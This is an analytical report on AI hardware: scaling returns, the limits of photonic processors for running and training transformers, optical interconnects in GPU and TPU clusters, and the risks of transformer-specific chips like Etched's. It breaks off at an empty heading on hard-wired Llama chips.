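Low utilisation in inference is weaker evidence of waste, because in decode it largely reflects limited memory bandwidth, which is Dettmers' point about moving data. Serving more users at once helps, but software can't make the memory faster. According to PodRocket's *The End of GPU Scaling*, when the two debated on a podcast, Dettmers returned to data movement and Fu to the unused capacity. Both can be right, because slower progress in chips makes the unused capacity more valuable.

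### Are the returns to scaling falling?

Even if chips keep improving, extra compute might improve models less than it used to. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones.

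Dubach (2026) summarises her evidence in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Two years of submissions to a public leaderboard show the same trend.

Comparing parameters exaggerates the saving in compute, though. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so the model with 1/22 of the parameters used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving in less than a year is still large, and it shows that methods and data improved. It doesn't show that a larger run with the new methods would have been wasted.

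Hooker's second point is that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss (the error in predicting text), not how well a model does useful tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho analyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. This unpredictability makes a huge training run a risky investment, but it also makes a plateau hard to predict.

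Falling returns to compute are not new. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by only 11%. Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, argues that "diminishing returns" should therefore mean results worse than the known curves predict. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that models became far more capable over the same years in which the measured returns were so poor.

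By that standard, the 2026 results don't support a plateau. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 155 in December 2025, when Dettmers suggested that progress might be levelling off. By September 2026 it had risen to 166. The index can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, so the rise doesn't refute Hooker's claim that methods now matter more.

The limit could instead be financial. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the compute gap between the largest models and cheaper ones may shrink if revenue from scaling doesn't grow fast enough. Dettmers similarly worries that if new methods improve models more than extra hardware does, a developer with enormous data centres will have paid for an advantage that smaller rivals don't need.

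### What the sceptics must say about light

Photonic processors are hard to fit into an argument based on transistors. A reader of Dettmers' essay objected that it ignores analog hardware, and the objection applies to optics too. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model puts no limit on multiplication by light. The chip history they present suggests that a new type of hardware can bring one very large gain.

Sceptics therefore have to base their case on the electronics around the optics. Zhu and colleagues model the power of the converters between analog and digital signals as

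power = constant × 2ᵇ × f

where b is the number of bits and f the number of conversions per second. Going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies it by 16, whereas a GPU typically loses only half its peak speed. Memory is the other obstacle. In the workload from *Defying Moore*, even infinitely fast arithmetic would make the whole job only 1/0.36, or 2.8, times faster if everything else stayed the same. An optical design can beat that figure only if it also reduces memory traffic, for example by keeping weights in place.

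Slower progress in transistors would give optical hardware more time to catch up with GPUs. But its converters, memory and control circuits are made of transistors too, so they would also improve more slowly.

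## Can optical processors run and train a transformer?

Most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying data by fixed weight matrices, which suits optics. Attention is harder because it multiplies two matrices that both depend on the text. Electronics have to do the steps between these multiplications, such as softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions. Every layer therefore has to convert data back and forth between electrical and optical signals, and the converters largely determine how precise and efficient the machine can be.

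### Precision, lost light and negative numbers

A digital-to-analog converter turns a stored number into a voltage, which sets the brightness or phase of the light. An analog-to-digital converter measures the output. In the model by Zhu and colleagues, each extra bit doubles the power of either converter, so eight bits use 16 times as much power as four, and sixteen use 256 times as much as eight. If an 8-bit conversion takes 1 picojoule, conversion at 16 bits would use about 0.5 picojoules per multiplication in a 1,000 × 1,000 device, over a third of what an H100 uses in total, and 64 picojoules per multiplication in an 8 × 8 device.

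Laser power rises with precision too. In the same model, it is proportional to

10^(L/10) × 2ᵇ

where L is the light lost on the way, in decibels, and b is the number of bits. Each extra bit doubles the laser power, and each 10 decibels of loss multiply it by ten. Losses add up quickly in large, flat circuits. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *SKYLIGHT*, give a loss of 0.13 decibels, or 3% of the light, where two silicon waveguides cross. A signal that crosses 256 waveguides loses 33 decibels, and the laser has to be about 2,000 times stronger to make up for it. Their own design puts the rows and columns in separate layers to avoid these crossings, and adds optical amplifiers.

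Negative numbers cost extra as well. In designs that encode numbers as brightness, splitting both factors by sign makes the hardware and its energy use two to four times larger, by Zhu and colleagues' estimate. A chip described by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, avoids the split weights by using two colours of light. Each input is the difference in brightness between the colours, so −0.6 could be 0.2 − 0.8. Both colours pass through one interferometer, which divides them between two detectors in opposite proportions. For a weight of −0.5, the first detector receives a quarter of the first colour and three quarters of the second:

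first detector: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65

second detector: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

The difference is 0.30, which is −0.6 × −0.5.

The chip has 16 × 16 weights, and single products were accurate to about 8.2 bits. For a 256 × 256 matrix, which the chip has to process in tiles, the team reports 9.9 bits, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. However, that figure compares the error with the largest sum the weights could produce. A typical sum of 256 terms with mixed signs is at most about a sixteenth of the largest, so the precision relative to a typical result is probably 6 bits at best.

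Ren and colleagues used the chip for the matrix multiplications in BERT-mini, a four-layer transformer, on the simple task of sorting news articles into four categories. The model classified 90.5% of them correctly, compared with 93.0% on ordinary electronics, so it made about a third more mistakes. Errors may matter more when a language model writes text, because each new token depends on the earlier ones and one mistake can lead to others.

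### When both matrices change

In attention, the model compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens before it. Queries and keys are both computed from the text, so neither can stay fixed in the hardware.

This is a serious problem for meshes of Mach-Zehnder interferometers (MZIs), which need a singular value decomposition and new phase settings for every new matrix. Zhu and colleagues report that this calculation can take a CPU about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix. At 5 billion vectors per second, the mesh could have processed 7.5 million vectors in that time. A faster processor would shorten the calculation, but many compact phase shifters would still need another 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds to change their settings.

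A mesh could still compute the rest of the model and leave attention to a GPU. For short texts, this leaves the GPU little of the work. In a model whose internal vectors have about 8,000 entries, attention accounts for about 3% of the matrix arithmetic at 2,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens it accounts for half, so even an infinitely fast mesh could at most double the speed.

Time-multiplexed crossbars avoid the problem by sending both matrices as pulses of light, and Lightmatter's processor avoids it by setting its weights electrically at the detectors. Ren and colleagues' chip computed the attention products in BERT-mini by loading both factors together.

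The drawback is that the device has to convert both factors every time. A crossbar reduces the number of conversions by using each pulse in a whole row or column of products. That works well in prefill, where thousands of queries are multiplied by the same keys, but in decode each user has only one new query per attention head. Models in which several heads share keys are better suited to a crossbar. In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads share each set of keys, so a converted key can be used in eight products instead of one.

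### Adding up the energy in simulation

The crossbar that used less energy per operation than a B200 exists only in the SimPhony simulator. Zhu and colleagues tested the optical designs on two tasks of 2.1 million multiplications each. The first multiplied four vectors by a fixed 512 × 1,024 weight matrix. The second compared four queries with 1,024 keys, and they did not test the mesh on it.

Most of the energy went into conversion, mainly in the digital-to-analog converters and modulators, rather than into lasers or moving data. When the team varied the design, larger cores and more colours improved efficiency by spreading the fixed overhead over more calculations. Increasing the clock speed brought diminishing gains. Higher precision sharply reduced efficiency, which Zhu and colleagues call a "precision wall".

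When the team considered both energy and chip area, the crossbar was competitive with the A100, a GPU two generations older than the B200. The crossbar's main weakness is the size of its optical components.

The simulated system is also very small, with a peak of 61 trillion operations per second, about 1/75 of the B200's 8-bit peak. Its weight matrix had half a million entries, while each feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 70B has 235 million, so a real model would depend much more on external memory. However, the test put optics at a disadvantage in one respect, because only four vectors shared each weight, far fewer than in a long prompt.

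Zhang and colleagues used the same simulator for a much larger core, which stores 144 × 256 weights in its optical circuit. Its peak is 342 trillion operations per second, or 23.7 trillion per second for each watt. On the image model ResNet-50, the simulated core processed 1.6 times as many images per joule as the team measured on an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The ratio is low because the core ran far below its peak. At 1,212 images per second and roughly 8 billion operations per image, it did about 10 trillion useful operations per second, or 3% of the peak. A large advantage in peak efficiency can therefore shrink to a modest one on a complete model, even in a simulation by the design's inventors.

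### Weights still come from memory

Patel and Singh point out that no practical optical memory exists for a language model's weights and KV cache. Even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for data from electronic memory.

The roofline bound gives the size of the problem. An optical tile with 2,048 × 2,048 weights that accepts 8 billion vectors per second has a peak of 67 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it received its weights from memory at the B200's 8 terabytes per second, it would need

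67 × 10¹⁵ / (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 8,400 operations per byte

to stay busy. Decode for one user does two operations with each 8-bit weight, so the tile would use 1/4,200 of its capacity and write no more tokens per second than a GPU with the same memory.

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, but this tile would need about 4,200. A 32,000-token conversation needs a 5.3-gigabyte cache, so the users' caches would take up 22 terabytes, more than a whole GB300 rack holds. Prefill and training can more easily process 4,200 tokens together, because they don't need a long cache for each one.

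Even there, the work other than matrix products limits the speedup. If matrix products take 60% of the time, a core that does them ten times faster makes the whole job 2.2 times faster, and an infinitely fast core makes it only 2.5 times faster.

#### Storing weights in the optical circuit

Some designs avoid reloading by storing the weights where the light passes. The best-developed option is phase-change material, which switches between a crystalline and a disordered state when heated. Its state determines how much light it absorbs and persists without power. Zhang and colleagues cite devices with up to 7 bits of precision that survive one million to 100 million rewrites. However, Dushaq, Tamalampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials*, say that such devices offer a handful of levels at most and that repeated heating damages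 the material. They propose a different material, in which a voltage moves copper ions, but they developed it and so have an interest in its success.

The bigger obstacle is how few weights an optical core can hold. Zhang and colleagues' core, which would fit within the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, holds 36,864. Storing a model with 70 billion weights would take 1.9 million of these cores, whereas two Cerebras wafers could hold it in ordinary SRAM.

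#### Using spare arithmetic to read less

Optics could also help with decoding indirectly, by doing extra arithmetic that reduces memory reads. A layer computes a token's key and value by multiplying the same input vector by two weight matrices. A server could store only the input vector, which in older models is half as large as the key and value together, and recompute both when needed.

GPUs are too slow at recomputing keys and values from saved vectors. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GB300 can read one saved vector for the model OPT-175B in 1.5 nanoseconds but needs 121 nanoseconds to recompute the key and value. The paper's design, OptiDecode, keeps the two weight matrices on up to 72 optical tiles while the saved vectors stream through. This suits optical hardware because the weights stay fixed for the whole history of a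 conversation. While one set of tiny mirrors holds the weights for the current layer, a second set loads those for the next.

The team, which includes engineers from Lumai, has modelled this system but not built it. With a text of 32,000 tokens, attention during decoding ran 1.92 to 1.99 times faster than on an ideal GPU with the same memory bandwidth. For a complete layer of OPT-175B, the speed-up was only 1.18 times, because the layer's weights still had to come from memory. Attention used an estimated 23% less energy than on a Blackwell Ultra GPU at its rated power. Even with tiles of 2,048 × 2,048, converters and receiver amplifiers accounted for 67% of that energy, and the laser for less than 3%.

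There is a more basic objection to OptiDecode. All eight models in the study have separate keys and values for every head, and many newer models don't. In each layer, Llama 3 70B saves

2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers

per token, while the layer's input vector has 8,192. Saving the input vector would make the memory traffic four times larger instead of halving it. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that sharing keys and values reduces the benefit, and suggest combining their method with other ways of shrinking the cache.

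*PRISM* (Park and Park, 2026) uses optics only to select which parts of the cache to read. A server can divide the cache into blocks and fetch only those that seem relevant to the current query, but it must first compare the query with a short signature of every block, which itself requires memory reads. In PRISM, microrings hold the signatures, and light carries the query to all of them at once. The selection depends only on how the blocks rank, so 4 to 6 bits of precision are enough, and the signatures change only once every 64 to 512 tokens.

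Park and Park tested this by running the language model Qwen2.5-7B with simulated hardware errors. The model read only the 32 best blocks, which reduced cache traffic 32-fold, and still found a planted piece of information in every test up to 64,000 tokens. A GPU can skip blocks too, so the optical hardware's only advantage is choosing the blocks more efficiently. Finding one planted fact is also easier than combining information from many parts of a text.

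### Why training is harder

Training suits optics in one respect, because each matrix processes many tokens before its weights change. But the backward pass adds two matrix products for each one in the forward pass, uses intermediate results saved from every layer, and ends by updating every weight. The saved results have to go into electronic memory, so training can't avoid conversion by keeping signals optical from layer to layer.

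Weight updates during training are usually tiny. If 8 bits cover the range from −1 to 1 evenly, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and an update of 0.0001 is lost in rounding. Digital systems avoid this by adding the updates to a more precise copy of the weights. An optical system could keep such a copy in its electronics.

The multiplications that produce the gradients can be less precise. DeepSeek used 8-bit floating-point numbers for most of the multiplications in training V3, and a common format of this kind covers magnitudes from 0.002 to 448. An 8-bit optical signal has only 256 evenly spaced levels, so a small gradient can be rounded to zero when the same range has to fit a large one. Shared scale factors would reduce this problem, but it is still unclear how many bits of optical precision are needed to train a large language model.

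Training also rewrites the weights constantly. A 15-trillion-token run with 4.2 million tokens per step changes every weight about 3.6 million times. Phase-change cells that survive a million rewrites would fail before the run ended. Cells that survive 100 million could finish it, unless the system also had to reload them with different parts of the model more than about 28 times per step.

Changing the weights also takes time. If an array needs 10 microseconds to do this and can then process 8 billion vectors per second, one per token, it must process 80,000 tokens with each matrix to spend at least half its time calculating. Some materials are faster, and Zhu and colleagues cite a lithium niobate processor that can update weights at more than 40 gigahertz. But settings that can be written quickly often don't last long. Dushaq and colleagues propose an ion-based material in which the longest-lasting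 settings are also the slowest to write. They consider this acceptable for running a model whose weights seldom change, but a problem for continuous learning.

### What researchers have trained with light

*Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) explains that a physical device has no built-in backward pass. One solution is to train a simulation of the device on an ordinary computer and copy the weights to the device. The device never matches the simulation perfectly, because real components vary and are noisy. More importantly for the speed of model creation, the ordinary computer still does all the training.

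In-situ backpropagation measures gradients on the optical device itself, so a computer doesn't have to calculate them. In an MZI mesh, light carrying the errors can travel backwards from the outputs and interfere with the forward light. The brightness where they interfere shows how each phase setting should change, as the review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes. Pai and colleagues demonstrated this in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks* (2023), with a three-layer network on a four-input silicon mesh.

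Ren and colleagues instead used their chip to compute the forward products, multiply the errors by the transposed weight matrices, and measure the products that make up the gradients. A controller then combined the measurements and updated the weights. They trained the network on a noisy version of XOR, where it had to recognise whether exactly one of two inputs was high. After 80 passes through 200 examples, the network was right 94% of the time. They also ran BERT-mini on the same chip, but didn't train it there.

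*Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a chip for recognising handwritten digits. The researchers first trained the network conventionally, then fine-tuned it on a simulation of the chip, which nobody has manufactured yet. The fine-tuning needs no backward pass. It randomly changes all 1,796 parameters at once, measures whether the result improves or worsens, and adjusts them accordingly. The number of passes per step doesn't depend on the number of parameters, whereas testing each parameter separately would take 3,592 passes.

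| Training with light | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pai and colleagues | three 4 × 4 matrices, 48 weights | above 94% on simple classification |
| Ren and colleagues | two layers on a chip with 256 weights | 94.0% on noisy XOR |
| *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* | 1,796 parameters, simulated | 94.49% on handwritten digits |

Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, about 18 million times as many as the largest network in the table. The random-nudge method tends to need many more steps to train a larger network, even though each step needs only two measurements at any size. Those measurements show whether one combined change helped, but not which parameters were responsible.

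Direct feedback alignment might scale better. It replaces the backward pass with fixed random matrices that carry the final error straight to each layer, and an optical device never has to rewrite those matrices. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists a system trained with this method that reached 96.33% accuracy on handwritten digits. Recognizing digits is very easy by the standards of modern machine learning, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for a large transformer.

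So far, the clearest benefit of training on an optical device is that the network learns to compensate for that device's flaws. To get this benefit for a language model, developers would still train it on GPUs or ASICs, then fine-tune it for the optical hardware, which would add a stage to model creation.

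## Does light help more as wiring than as arithmetic?

Developers train the leading language models on electronic chips, but large training runs already use optical fibres to carry data between racks of GPUs or TPUs. Manufacturers are now moving the optics closer to the chips. Better links can shorten a run because chips spend part of each step exchanging data.

### Why training chips exchange data

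Developers usually divide a training run in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change, so that all the copies stay identical.

In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold a piece of every matrix and must combine their partial results in every layer. In expert parallelism, which mixture-of-experts models use, the experts sit on different chips, and each token's data travels to its experts and back. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models have 64 to 896 experts, with 8 to 16 typically active per token.

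### An all-reduce in numbers

An all-reduce adds up numbers held by different chips and gives every chip the total. In a ring of four chips, each one divides its gradients into quarters. At every step, it passes a quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After three steps, each chip has the complete sum for one quarter, and three more steps pass the finished quarters around. Each chip sends six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of its gradients. For n chips,

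time = 2(n − 1)/n × size of the gradients / link speed

Suppose 10,000 B200s train a 70-billion-parameter model on 4.2 million tokens per step. The 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of arithmetic takes 0.19 seconds at 40% of peak speed. If eight chips share each copy of the model, each has 17.5 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients and must send about 35 gigabytes. At the 100 gigabytes per second that Madhavan and colleagues give for links between racks, that takes 0.35 seconds. Even if the chips do all their arithmetic while sending this data, the step takes 0.35 seconds, and faster chips would not shorten it.

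Dividing each copy among more chips reduces this traffic but adds tensor-parallel traffic, because each of the 80 layers needs four all-reduces per step. Links within a rack carry 900 gigabytes per second:

| Chips per copy | Gradients, between racks | Partial results, within the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 s | 0.03 s |
| 16 | 0.18 s | 0.07 s |
| 64 | 0.04 s | 0.31 s |

The chips have to wait for most of the partial results because the next layer needs them, so a step takes about 0.26 seconds with 16 chips per copy. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would shorten the step only to 0.18 seconds, because the links between racks would then become the limit. Making the links within the rack four times faster would instead shorten it to 0.21 seconds.

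### What copper costs

Most links within a rack are copper. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) gives the reach of a passive copper cable as about 1 metre at 224 gigabits per second per lane, and predicts only tens of centimetres at twice that rate. Designers therefore have to pack chips with fast links tightly together, which makes the rack harder to power and cool.

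Link speed has also grown more slowly than computing speed. According to Madhavan and colleagues, NVIDIA's GPUs became 2,358 times faster at computing over ten years, while NVLink, which connects GPUs in a rack, became 22 times faster. The first figure appears to compare 16-bit operations with 4-bit ones, so lower precision would account for a factor of four. Even without that factor, computing speed grew more than 25 times as much as link speed.

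Optical links reach up to a kilometre, but converting the signals takes energy. The table uses the estimates of Bernadskiy and colleagues, who work for Lightmatter, and applies them to a GPU that sends 1.8 terabytes per second:

| Link | Energy per bit | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5 pJ | 72 W |
| Pluggable optical module | 21 pJ | 302 W |
| Co-packaged optics | 12 pJ | 173 W |
| Lightmatter's Passage interposer | 4.3 pJ | 62 W |

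A pluggable module, or transceiver, fits into the front panel of a switch. Technicians can replace it easily, but the electrical signal must cross the circuit board to reach it, and the module uses power to clean up the signal. NVIDIA said in 2024 that pluggable optics for the NVLink connections in a Blackwell rack would have needed 20 kilowatts, a sixth of the rack's power budget.

Co-packaged optics put the converters in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path from inches to millimetres. NVIDIA claims five times better power efficiency than with pluggable modules. The cloud company Lambda estimates a smaller saving for a complete switch, which would use 3.95 kilowatts instead of 7.0, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda, Cutting 3kW Per Rack*.

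An optical interposer is a layer of silicon under the processor that contains channels for light. An ordinary chip sends data out through its edges, where the connections compete with the HBM for space. Passage lets data leave from anywhere on the chip's surface, and each fibre carries up to 16 colours of light. The table's energy figure for Passage comes from its manufacturer and assumes an efficient electrical connection that depends on the chip's design.

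### Google's mirrors

An ordinary switch converts light to electrical signals, reads where each packet of data should go, and converts it back. An optical circuit switch skips these steps. In Google's version, tiny mirrors tilt to send the light from one fibre into another. The switch doesn't need replacing when data rates rise, but it can't route individual packets, so it works best when the same chips exchange data for a long time.

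Google uses these switches to connect blocks of TPUs. If a block fails, the mirrors can connect a spare one in its place, and operators can arrange the blocks to suit a particular model. Google reported in 2023 that the switches and their optics made up less than 5% of the cost and 3% of the power of its TPU v4 machines. It also reported that redesigning its general data-centre network around such switches cut power use by about 40% and capital cost by 30%. Those savings don't necessarily apply to TPU clusters.

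The port count of mirror-based switches is hard to match on a chip. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) compares the 136 ports on Google's switch with eight on a laboratory prototype from PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company.

Mixture-of-experts models are less suited to fixed connections, because their traffic changes as tokens go to different experts. *MixNet* (2025) describes a network that rearranges its optical connections during training. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, it reports that Mixtral 8×22B training steps were on average 1.5 times faster than with a fixed optical layout, and up to 1.6 times faster than with a conventional network that lacks the capacity to serve all its chips at once. The network is only nearly as fast as a conventional one with full capacity, so any advantage over that would have to come from lower cost.

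### What is in use and what is only planned

By late 2026, co-packaged optics had reached the switches between racks but not the links within them:

| Equipment | Status |
|---|---|
| Google's optical circuit switches | in use in TPU clusters |
| NVIDIA's photonics switches at Lambda | in use, with more than 10,000 GPUs |
| NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet switches with co-packaged optics | shipping to selected partners |
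| Broadcom's Bailly switch | limited shipments |
| Lightmatter's near-packaged optics, which sit beside the chip's package | planned for 2027 |
| NVIDIA's optical NVLink | planned for 2028 |
| Lightmatter's co-packaged optics | samples planned for 2027, large volumes from late 2028 |
| Optical converters on NVIDIA's interposers | prototype, for systems after 2028 |
| Lightmatter's optical interposer | planned for 2029 or later |

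NVIDIA announced full production of the Spectrum-X switches in August 2026, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？* (2026). The phrase "selected partners" in the table comes from TrendForce's more cautious description, cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. TrendForce also warns that factories may struggle to make enough working optical parts.

NVIDIA's Rubin generation uses copper NVLink within the rack and co-packaged optics in its Ethernet switches. Optical NVLink is due in 2028 with the Feynman generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026), and would connect 576 or 1,152 GPU packages, compared with 72 in a Blackwell rack. NVIDIA will also offer a copper version of Feynman, so it evidently doesn't expect every customer to need the larger system.

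Lightmatter's chief executive, Nicholas Harris, gave the company's dates in 聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter 揭 CPO 放量時程 日月光、創意參與矽光子布局*. He says all three of its link technologies already run in laboratory racks. He also warns of shortages of lasers and fibre, because optical links within a group of tightly connected chips could need 10 to 100 times as much fibre as the links between groups.

### How much faster training becomes

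Lambda's cluster in Quebec offers the best evidence from working equipment, but Lambda measured the network rather than training time. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports the same throughput as with pluggable modules and 3.8 to 10.1% lower latency, the delay before data arrives. The optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for the pluggable modules. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's account of the tests omits their dates and duration.

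Lower latency hardly affects large exchanges. In the example with 16 chips per copy, 625 copies share their gradients in 1,248 steps. Even at 10 microseconds per step, the total delay is 12 milliseconds. Cutting that delay by a tenth would save about 1 millisecond from a 260-millisecond training step, or nothing if the chips keep calculating during the exchange.

Fewer failures may help more. Lambda estimates that a cluster of 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 pluggable modules, according to Converge Digest, and one failed link can stall a whole run. NVIDIA claims its photonics switches are up to 15 times more reliable. The benefit depends on how often links cause interruptions. In Meta's report on Llama 3, network switches and cables caused 35 of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time training. If all interruptions wasted about the same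 amount of time, perfect links would have saved less than 1% of the run's time. Larger clusters have more links that can fail, so they could gain more.

A developer can use the saved power to run more chips. For 10,368 GPUs, Lambda puts the saving at 658 kilowatts, enough for 470 more GPUs, an increase of 4.5%. For 41,472 GPUs, which need far more switches per GPU, the increase is 7.6%. The real gain would be smaller, because these estimates include each GPU's rated power but not the power used by its share of processors and cooling.

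Lightmatter found much larger gains when it modeled links that do not yet exist as products. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculated training times for a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 32,768 GPUs. They compared groups of 144 GPU packages connected by copper links at 1.8 terabytes per second with groups of 512 connected by Passage links at 4 terabytes per second.

| Comparison | Training speed-up with Passage |
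|---|---|
| Same group size, faster links only | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Faster links and larger groups, 32 experts, one active per token | 1.6 times |
| Faster links and larger groups, 256 experts, eight active per token | 2.7 times |

The group size matters because experts that don't fit into a group have to exchange data over Ethernet at 200 gigabytes per second. With many small experts, each token's data goes to more places, so more of it takes this slower route.

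The 2.7-fold speed-up is a best case for Passage, and any optical link that connects as many chips would provide much of it. NVIDIA's planned optical NVLink would allow even larger groups. Software can also avoid much of the traffic. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer with eight active per token, as in Lightmatter's best case, and DeepSeek trained it on H800s, export versions of the H100 with slower links. The team sent each token to at most four servers and overlapped nearly all communication with arithmetic, but had to reserve 20 of each GPU's 132 processor cores for moving data. Faster links could free some of those cores, but they clearly could not have given that team a 2.7-fold speed-up.

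Lightmatter's newer model covers prefill instead of training. Madhavan and colleagues calculate that links four times as fast and groups of 1,152 GPUs would process prompts 2.2 to 2.9 times faster on current chips. That speedup could help with rollouts that involve long prompts, but the calculation is weak evidence of how quickly a language model would write its answers.

Optics can't remove the delay between distant data centres. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so a round trip between sites 100 kilometres apart takes about a millisecond. As clusters outgrow the power supply of a single site, developers will have to exchange data between sites less often or schedule other computation while the data travels.

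### Lightmatter's turn to links

Lightmatter now concentrates on links between chips. In the foreword to its April 2025 account of the optical processor that ran BERT, the company wrote that "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips".

The same kinds of components are useful sooner in links because a link needs much less precision. A receiver in a typical optical link only has to distinguish two or four levels of brightness, and error-correcting codes can repair occasional mistakes. An 8-bit optical multiplier has to distinguish 256 levels, and small errors pass into the next calculation. A link also replaces equipment that data centres already buy, and customers don't have to adapt their models to it.

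Lightmatter's decision is evidence that a company with a working optical processor saw a better or earlier market in links, but not that optical computing will fail. Lightmatter now sells links, so its statement also serves its business, and Lumai and Q.ANT are still developing processors. Salience Labs has also changed direction. *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the company, founded in 2021 to build optical processors, now wants to sell an optical switch.

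Press reports sometimes describe optical links as if they were processors. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, covers a Peking University system whose optical chips carry data between electronic FPGAs. The reported 100-fold gain is for running models, not training them, and comes from new algorithms as well as the links.

Optical links make it easier to keep scaling with GPUs and ASICs. Google uses them with TPUs, Lambda uses them with GPUs, and Lightmatter plans to connect other companies' custom chips to NVIDIA's switches. Optical links also make it harder for photonic processors to compete, because they reduce the time GPUs spend waiting for data.

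## Does a specialised chip outlast the model it was built for?

Optical links carry data for any model, so a new model design doesn't make them obsolete. A processor can depend much more on the model's design, because engineers can make a chip faster by tailoring it to a particular model. The chip then loses value when developers move to a different one.

### From GPU to hard-wired chip

The table shows which changes a finished chip can cope with at four degrees of specialisation:

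| | New weights | New layer sizes | New kind of layer | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TPU | yes | yes, some inefficiently | usually, with more software work | yes |
| Transformer-only chip | yes | yes, within limits | no | no |
| Hard-wired chip | only small additions | no | no | no |

A TPU is less flexible than a GPU, mainly because it handles fewer matrix shapes well and has less ready-made software. A transformer-only chip still loads its weights from memory, but its circuits can carry out only a transformer's sequence of operations, which leaves more room for multipliers. A hard-wired chip has one model's weights built into its circuits, so it avoids the memory reads that limit a GPU during decode.

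### Etched's change of plan

Gavin Uberti, Robert Wachen and Chris Zhu founded Etched in 2022, betting that transformers would take over AI. Two years later they announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformer models. Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA* reports their claim that a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s. At the time they had a design but no working chip, according to CzechCrunch's *Sekli s Harvardem kvůli AI čipům*. Sohu was to use the same TSMC 4-nanometre technology as the H100, so better transistors could not explain a 20-fold gain per chip. Nearly all of the gain would have had to come from specialisation and lower precision.

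Etched admitted in its announcement that a new model architecture would make its chips "useless". TechPowerUp compared them with Ethereum mining ASICs, which became worthless when the cryptocurrency stopped using mining.

Etched had a working chip by 2026 and had changed how it described the product. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) emphasises two other features, a pool of memory shared by many chips and a supply voltage less than half that of most AI chips. By the CV²f rule, halving the voltage cuts the energy of each switching operation to a quarter, though transistors also switch more slowly, so the chip needs more of them. Neither feature requires the model to be a transformer.

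In August, Etched (2026) said its systems were already running large mixture-of-experts models and "non-transformer designs". Converge Digest lists Mamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism, among the models Etched says it runs. Kleiner Perkins, one of the company's investors, says the original bet has expanded to inference in general. But in June, Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* described the chip as hard-wired for transformers, so it is unclear how much of the original restriction remains.

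Etched shipped its first rack in July, to the trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street says it is pleased with the early results, but it also led a $700 million funding round that valued Etched at $21 billion. When Etched announced more than $1 billion in contracts in June, it had published no third-party benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026). Forkast adds that nobody has independently confirmed the claim about Mamba. Even so, Etched bet everything on one architecture and now advertises support for others, which suggests that few customers wanted a chip limited to one.

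### Llama in silicon

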